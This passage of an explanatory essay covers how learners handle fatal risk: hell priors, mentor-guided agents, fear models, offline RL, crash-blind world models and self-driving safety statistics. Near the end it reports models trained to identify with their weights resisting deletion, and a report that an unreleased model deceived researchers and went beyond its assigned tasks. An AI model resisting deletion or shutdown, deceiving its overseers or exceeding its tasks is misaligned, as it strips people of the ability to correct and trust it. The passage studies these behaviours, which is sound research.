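because it earns nothing if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't. An agent that expects to earn more than ε by obeying will therefore obey. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will sit in a corner for an expected reward of 0.02 even if it could earn 0.9 by standing up. It rebels only if obedience comes to look almost worthless, since it then has little to lose.

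*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives every environment a hell version, in which disobeying a prescribed policy leads to hell, and assigns it a much higher prior than the original. AIXI gets no evidence against the hell version by obeying, because obedience is safe in both environments. This differs from surviving a real risk, which is evidence for the hypothesis that there was no risk.

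Leike and Hutter proved that, for any policy an agent with a finite lifetime might follow, some prior of this kind makes that policy the only optimal one. The weight AIXI gives a hypothesis depends on the programming language used to measure the hypothesis's length, and nobody has found a language that is clearly right. The dogmatic prior is contrived, but an agent with that prior could not discover this from its own record.

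Thompson sampling, which Meulemans and colleagues suggest as a remedy, is one of the methods that lead to ruin when a danger is real. As with the hot stove effect, the agent can correct a mistaken fear only by testing it. Because the test kills the agent if the fear is correct, the agent needs information from another source.

### Asking for help

An agent facing the two doors could watch somebody who knows which one is safe. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its world and works out the best action if that hypothesis is true. It takes that action itself only if every hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would sometimes take it too. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result.

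Kosoy proved that regret then grows no faster than the 3/4 power of the agent's planning horizon, and the number of requests for help no faster than the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long multiplies the limit on regret by 1,000 and the limit on requests by 10. The proof covers a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of situations.

Real situations rarely repeat exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for infinitely many possible situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's.

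The goal was for this regret to go to zero as T grows, which is much stricter than requiring the average regret per round to go to zero. An agent that adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each of a million rounds has a tiny average risk per round, but a 63% chance of catastrophe overall.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. The agent learns only from the mentor. The algorithm therefore doesn't use the agent's survival as evidence, so a lucky run can't mislead it.

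The agent does need some way to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide on an X-ray. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the doctor would treat the smaller one adds at most one percentage point of risk.

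This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divided the range of situations into many small sections, where knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and if half of its guesses are wrong, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

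To rule this out, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of situations on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. In that version, the situations also can't be too concentrated in one small region.

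The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It then proposes an action from a policy chosen according to these weights, which keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked the mentor for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation isn't similar enough, or there is none, the agent asks again. This limits the harm of each mistake, because any action the agent takes without asking is one the mentor chose in a similar situation.

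Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The 2025 algorithm lowers the limit on questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows how many times smaller these limits become when T grows by a factor of a million.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2025 |
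| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

If ten numbers describe the agent's surroundings, a million times as many rounds doesn't quite halve the share of rounds in which it may have to ask for help. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the guarantee would be almost useless for a robot with a camera unless it had a much shorter description of its surroundings.

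The guarantee also makes the agent only about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per round, the mentor and the agent will both almost certainly suffer one within 10,000 rounds, even though the agent's regret relative to the mentor will be close to zero.

### From staying alive to doing well

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single life could also earn high rewards while asking its mentor for help less and less often. The 2025 paper proved that it can. It measures regret by comparing separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that chooses Hell when the mentor chooses Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

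Plaut and colleagues treat a step as a possible catastrophe if it might take the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this sense will usually visit much the same states as the mentor and so earn much the same rewards. If it strays, it loses at most one unit of reward per round. Over T rounds, its total regret is therefore at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophes. The regret for catastrophes shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the average reward lost per round does too.

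The algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and building its list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. It also learns nothing from near misses. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who is more careful about food after serious food poisoning, and they would like future agents to learn this way when no mentor is available.

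### Curiosity with a chaperone, and pessimism

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from watching its mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so it asks less and less often. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor decide on about 7% of steps.

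Mentee explores safely, but when it isn't exploring, it can still walk into a trap that it has wrongly ruled out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to prevent this too. Their agent lists its hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. It usually consults its mentor when the mentor could do much better under a randomly chosen hypothesis, and always does so when every option has a worst case of zero.

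The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, including one that the designers never thought of. For every world on the agent's list of possibilities, there is another that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Until E happens, the second predicts everything as well as the first, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true world's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking that second world seriously and won't cause E. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

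(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world. This is the fear from the dogmatic prior put to good use. The mentor stops it from being paralysing, since the agent loses its fear of E if the mentor causes E and rewards continue.

Keeping this probability low requires extreme caution. If w is 1/2 and c is 1/1,000, β must be at least 99.9995% to keep the probability below 1%. The agent then has to plan for the worst case among nearly all the possibilities it can imagine, which no computer could do in a complicated world. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

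The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor drives across a frozen lake once and survives, the theorem gives no guarantee that the agent won't drive across it every day.

### Remembering what killed you

An agent that gets many lives can still forget what killed it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that use a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. As such an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, fewer of its recent experiences involve one, so the network forgets the danger and the agent goes back and dies again. This is the opposite of the hot stove effect, in which the cat stays afraid of stoves because it avoids them.

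Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the chance that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. After each death, the program stores the last few states before it in a permanent list of dangerous states. It keeps a separate list of safe ones and trains the fear model on equal numbers of both. The agent then learns to value an action at

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

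where r is the immediate reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, F(s′) is the fear model's output there, and λ sets how much fear counts.

In one test, the agent got more reward the higher it climbed a hill, but died if it went over the edge. An ordinary agent soon learned to stop in time, then forgot and walked off again. Agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the fear model sometimes gave a warning only five moves before the pole fell, which was too late. It worked better when it gave milder warnings earlier.

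The results on Atari video games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and died less often than the ordinary agent. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it learned to score while the ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often.

Fear reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with an accurate fear model, the loss is at most λ times the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone. If λ is 0.5 and that probability is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

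The fear model overestimates risk when dangerous states are rare, because half of its training examples are dangerous however rare such states are. Suppose 1% of states are dangerous and a certain view of the road is equally common in dangerous and safe states. The true risk when the agent sees that view is 1%, but a perfectly trained fear model would estimate it at 50%. The overestimate is useful in an agent that would otherwise forget the danger, but whoever chooses λ has to allow for it.

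The method also can't protect an agent from its first death, because its list of dangerous states is empty until then. An agent with only one life would get no benefit from the list unless somebody had already filled it with states from other robots' crashes.

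## Shutdown and catastrophe as seen by trained AI systems

Most AI systems can learn from their own fatal mistakes in training, unlike a robot with only one life. Training consists of many *episodes*, or separate attempts at a task, and the system's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does, carry over from one episode to the next. If a simulated car drives off a bridge, the episode ends, and the training program adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The learner's deaths therefore count as data, like any other outcome. If 40 of 1,000 episodes end in a crash, the rule of succession gives a risk of 41/1,002, or about 4%, for the next episode.

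This usually changes once the system is in use. Developers tend to leave the weights fixed, so a running system keeps what it learns in stored notes or in its *context*, the material it is currently working from. A system that learns only during a single deployment can learn only from experience it has survived. If somebody ends the run and deletes both the notes and the context, no later run can learn from how it ended.

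Whether an event counts as a death depends on what the learner is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a language model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the running process, the family of models it belongs to, its goal, or its preferences. Stopping the process ends none of the others. The learner can learn about a hazard from such an ending only if the ending leaves a trace in whatever makes the next decision.

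### How an ending enters the learning target

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total reward they expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. When an episode ends, the program needs a rule for V(s′). *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface, distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Termination* means the agent reached a state that ends the task, such as a crash. V(s′) is then zero, as in a trap without rewards. *Truncation* means time ran out. The agent could have continued, so the program keeps using its estimate for the last state. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library, uses the same rule.

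Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an episode ends after three steps. If the robot could have continued forever, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

| Step | Target if the robot is destroyed after step 3 | Target if time runs out after step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 10 |

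*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending. For a robot in no danger that earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, a three-step limit treated this way would make its value at step 1 seem to be 2.71 instead of 10. The opposite mistake is to treat the robot's destruction as a time limit. The learning target would then include an estimate of future rewards that the wrecked robot can't earn, and no later step would correct the estimate, because a wrecked robot never acts.

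The hazard affects the value estimate V only through how often fatal steps appear in the data, because the target has no term for it. If the robot earns a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and each step has a 10% chance of destroying the robot, then about one target in ten is 1 and the rest are 1 + 0.9V. V therefore settles at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26. If somebody removed the fatal steps from the data, V would settle at 10.

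A simulator can also treat a dangerous event as a partial death. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), breaking a safety rule multiplies the value of all later rewards by e^(−λc), where c is the severity of the violation and λ sets how heavily severity counts. If λ is 1 and c is 0.5, later rewards count for 61% of their normal value. The simulation continues, so the learner still sees what happens next, which a real death would prevent.

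### Records that stop before the failure

A program can't learn by crashing a real robot thousands of times or trying arbitrary treatments on patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the alternative, *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without acting itself. The worst outcomes are often missing from such records because people step in to prevent them or stop recording.

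In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that a program trained on recorded behaviour can become cautious rather than underestimate danger. In one example, the program had to reach a key on a grid while avoiding lava. The recorded runs that touched lava stopped early, while the others continued to the end of the episode. The program still learned to reach the key when the true rewards were replaced with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards reversed, whereas a program that copied the recorded behaviour failed.

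It succeeded because offline methods are often pessimistic about anything the record doesn't cover. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of zero, the worst possible reward is −1 per step, and a full run lasts 1,000 steps. If a run stops after 50 steps, a fully pessimistic program assumes a reward of −1 for each of the 950 missing steps, so it scores that run at −950 and a complete run at 0. It learns to stay in situations where the recorded runs continue, even though the recorded rewards don't favor any action over another.

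Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. For simulated robots that hop or walk, recording stopped when the robot fell, and in most of the datasets the longer runs were also the better ones. When training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final step of each run that ended in a fall. The two algorithms with provable pessimism still generally learned to move well on datasets where longer runs were better, and they kept the robots upright for longer. For a simulated running robot, every recorded run lasted 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate which runs were better. Agents trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

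In another test, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a safety benchmark before training. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised methods, which had used all the data, except on tasks that involved moving in circles. A program can therefore avoid a danger missing from its training data if it treats gaps in the data as dangerous. But it hasn't learned how great the danger is, and it would avoid a harmless gap just as strongly.

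### World models that predict a safe ending

A *world model* predicts what will follow an action, for example by generating a video. Without pessimism, such a model can make the opposite error and fail to predict a catastrophe. Recorded drives almost always end safely, partly because drivers avoid most potential crashes in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on scenes from 100 real crashes, starting half a second before impact. Vista generated a crash in 9 of them and GEM in 12. In one of Vista's videos, a van crossing the road vanished.

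The researchers trained a new model on roughly equal parts ordinary driving and a collection of accident videos. It generated a crash in 86 of the 100 scenes. On harmless clips from the same accident collection, it generated a false crash 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the older models. The researchers also used the new model and Vista to decide whether to brake as a dummy crossed in front of a research van. Once the dummy was crossing, the decision was to brake every time with the new model and 30% of the time with Vista. Before that, the new model led to unnecessary braking at 10% of decision points, always just before the dummy moved.

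The new model differed from the others in its training objective as well as its data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing crashes mattered. Crashes were also far more common in its training data than on real roads. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary clips comes just before a crash, and the model generates a false crash in 1% of the others. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its predicted crashes would then be real. Such predictions may be acceptable for deciding when to brake, but they would be a very bad estimate of risk.

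Robot world models have the same bias. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a model instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton showed it lifting the carton cleanly. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of data more directly by leaving the models' design and training objective unchanged. The researchers altered successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and added both the failures and the surviving successes to the training data.

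A model with the same amount of extra training on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 verified failures. Four models retrained with the new data did so for 38% on average, but the best of them also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of real successes, up from 31%. On another group of tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5% of failures even before the repair. But they also predicted failure for about 99% of successes, which shows that an overly pessimistic model can be as uninformative as an overly optimistic one.

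The choice of failures also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared their altered demonstrations with an equal number of fresh failures by the robot's own control program. The average gap between the values predicted for successes and for failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the fresh failures. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a success, so it shows which change of action led to the failure.

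### Failed runs in the training of language agents

Language models that carry out tasks, such as running commands on a computer, often learn only from successful attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which developers collect many attempts and train the model to imitate those that succeeded. Imitating whole failed attempts makes the model worse because it copies the mistakes, but dropping them leaves few examples of hard tasks. If 90% of attempts at an easy task succeed and 5% at a hard one, equal numbers of attempts produce 18 easy examples for every hard one. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) addresses this shortage by recovering useful actions from failed attempts.

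Training can use failures in other ways. *Trial and Error* (2024) trained models on pairs of failed and successful runs at the same task, which worked better than imitating successes alone. *AgentHER* (2026) replaces a failed run's goal with one the agent did achieve, so the run becomes a successful example.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared failed and successful runs as training material. A model with 32 billion weights solved 16.1% of test tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, 15.4% after 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and 20.6% after 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. A model with 8 billion weights solved 3.5% after training on the failed runs and 10.5% after DeepSeek's successful ones. The larger model evidently picked up useful working habits from the failures, but that doesn't mean it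 learned to judge risks.

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that leaving failed steps in an agent's context made it less likely to finish the task. The researchers therefore rewarded agents in training for the share of their commands that were valid, which also reduced the number of failures in the context.

An agent's ability to do a task is separate from its ability to predict whether it will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started a task. All of them were overconfident, with average predictions 13 to 38 percentage points above their true success rates on one benchmark and 15 to 41 points above on a harder one. Training on successes alone might contribute to this, but overconfidence has many possible causes.

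### What language models believe about shutdown

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. Its statements about being shut down therefore come largely from text about other systems, such as news of retired models, company policies and science fiction. Its developers may also train it on statements about itself. Switching off a running copy doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can learn from the shutdown only if somebody adds a record of it to later training data.

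Text about other systems can still be good evidence of a model's own risk, as neighbours' deaths are for a person. Suppose a model reads that a company retired all ten of its earlier models within two years of release. With a uniform prior on the retirement rate, it should put the chance that the next one is retired as quickly at 11/12, without having survived anything itself. The estimate could be out of date, because the training text ends before the model's own release.

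Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language models accurately estimate their chance of being shut down. The closest studies are about models' attitudes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether one system should replace another, casting the model as the system in use, its possible replacement or a neutral party. The answers can reveal a bias towards the model's own side, but not how likely it thinks a shutdown is.

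Hao and Ho showed that a small amount of text can change what a model treats as its own ending. They trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of the five meanings of "I". The dialogues expressed no preferences or intentions. Models taught that they were their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights. These models approved 74% of proposals to shut down their current deployment when an identical one would replace it, but only 18% when the replacement was unrelated.

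A test of how accurately an AI system predicts its own shutdown would have to specify what might be shut down. A running process may be almost certain to end today while the model's weights remain in use for years, so an answer of "99%" could be a good forecast for the process and a bad one for the weights.

### Miles without a death

People outside an AI system can keep a record that continues after the system fails. The best example is self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A hundred cars driving day and night at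 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that this 95% isn't the probability that the cars are safe, which depends on a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. The method considers every complete prior that fits the beliefs the assessors are willing to state, and uses the one that gives the most cautious result.

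Suppose engineers begin with a confidence θ that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most cautious prior puts all of θ at exactly a tenth, and the rest just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to detect. If p is the human rate and ε is a tenth of it, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human after n miles without a death is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

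| Initial confidence that the car is at least ten times safer (θ) | Miles without a death needed to be 95% sure it is at least as safe as a human |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good evidence from before the test can thus reduce the test driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles, but sceptical assessors need more miles than Kalra and Paddock's method does. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher behind the Bayesian approach defends starting with some confidence in a car's safety, since nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first.

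Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation, which applies only to a record without deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths more or fewer could change the conclusion.

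Injuries are common enough to compare directly. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less. They probably kill fewer people too, but how many fewer depends on whether their crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers.

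A total also combines miles driven with different software and in different conditions. Waymo had driven only 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026), so more than a third of its record dates from 2026. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a fair comparison has to match the places, road types and operating conditions. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). If one mile in a thousand had been in such zones, Waymo's record there would cover only 271,000 miles. Even with no serious crashes in that distance, the rate could be as high as one per 90,000 miles.

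### Safety cases and staged release

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An accident-free record can be part of one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start with a small deployment and expand it as the record of safe operation grows. It also describes ways to count experience with an older version towards a new one, if developers have reason to think the update is an improvement.

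Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from an early failure but can't replace evidence from before the release. Suppose assessors have a uniform prior on the chance of catastrophe per use and accept a 10% risk at each stage. After n safe uses, the next stage can add about n/9 more. Going from 1,000 uses to a million takes about 66 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a catastrophe is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 1 in 1,000. If the assessors instead have good reason to be 99% sure that the system has no catastrophic fault, that chance is at least 99%. The safety case then depends mainly on what justifies the 99%, such as knowledge of the mechanism or tests in which failures do no harm.

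The same applies to a language model that has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as three per billion, which would mean about 30 catastrophes in the next ten billion conversations. The record is even weaker evidence about a new use, such as controlling a laboratory, if none of those conversations gave the model a chance to do comparable harm.

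### Models that never reached the public

The public record of AI systems also leaves out models that developers decide not to release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

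The public can't have accidents with an unreleased model, so the absence of public accident reports is no evidence of how safe it was. Released models are also a biased sample for estimating how often training produces unsafe models, because developers chose them after seeing their test results. Suppose developers train 100 models, 20 of them unsafe, and their tests stop 15 of the unsafe models and 4 of the safe ones. Of the 81 models released, 5 are unsafe, or about 6%. Using that figure for all trained models would understate the true rate of 20% by a factor of about three. But 6% is the right figure for a customer choosing a released model at random, because passing the tests is evidence that a model is safe.

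That evidence gets weaker if developers keep adjusting a failed model until it passes. An unsafe model in this example has a 25% chance of passing. If a developer tests five unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 76%. Outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence from a pass is unless they know how many versions failed first.
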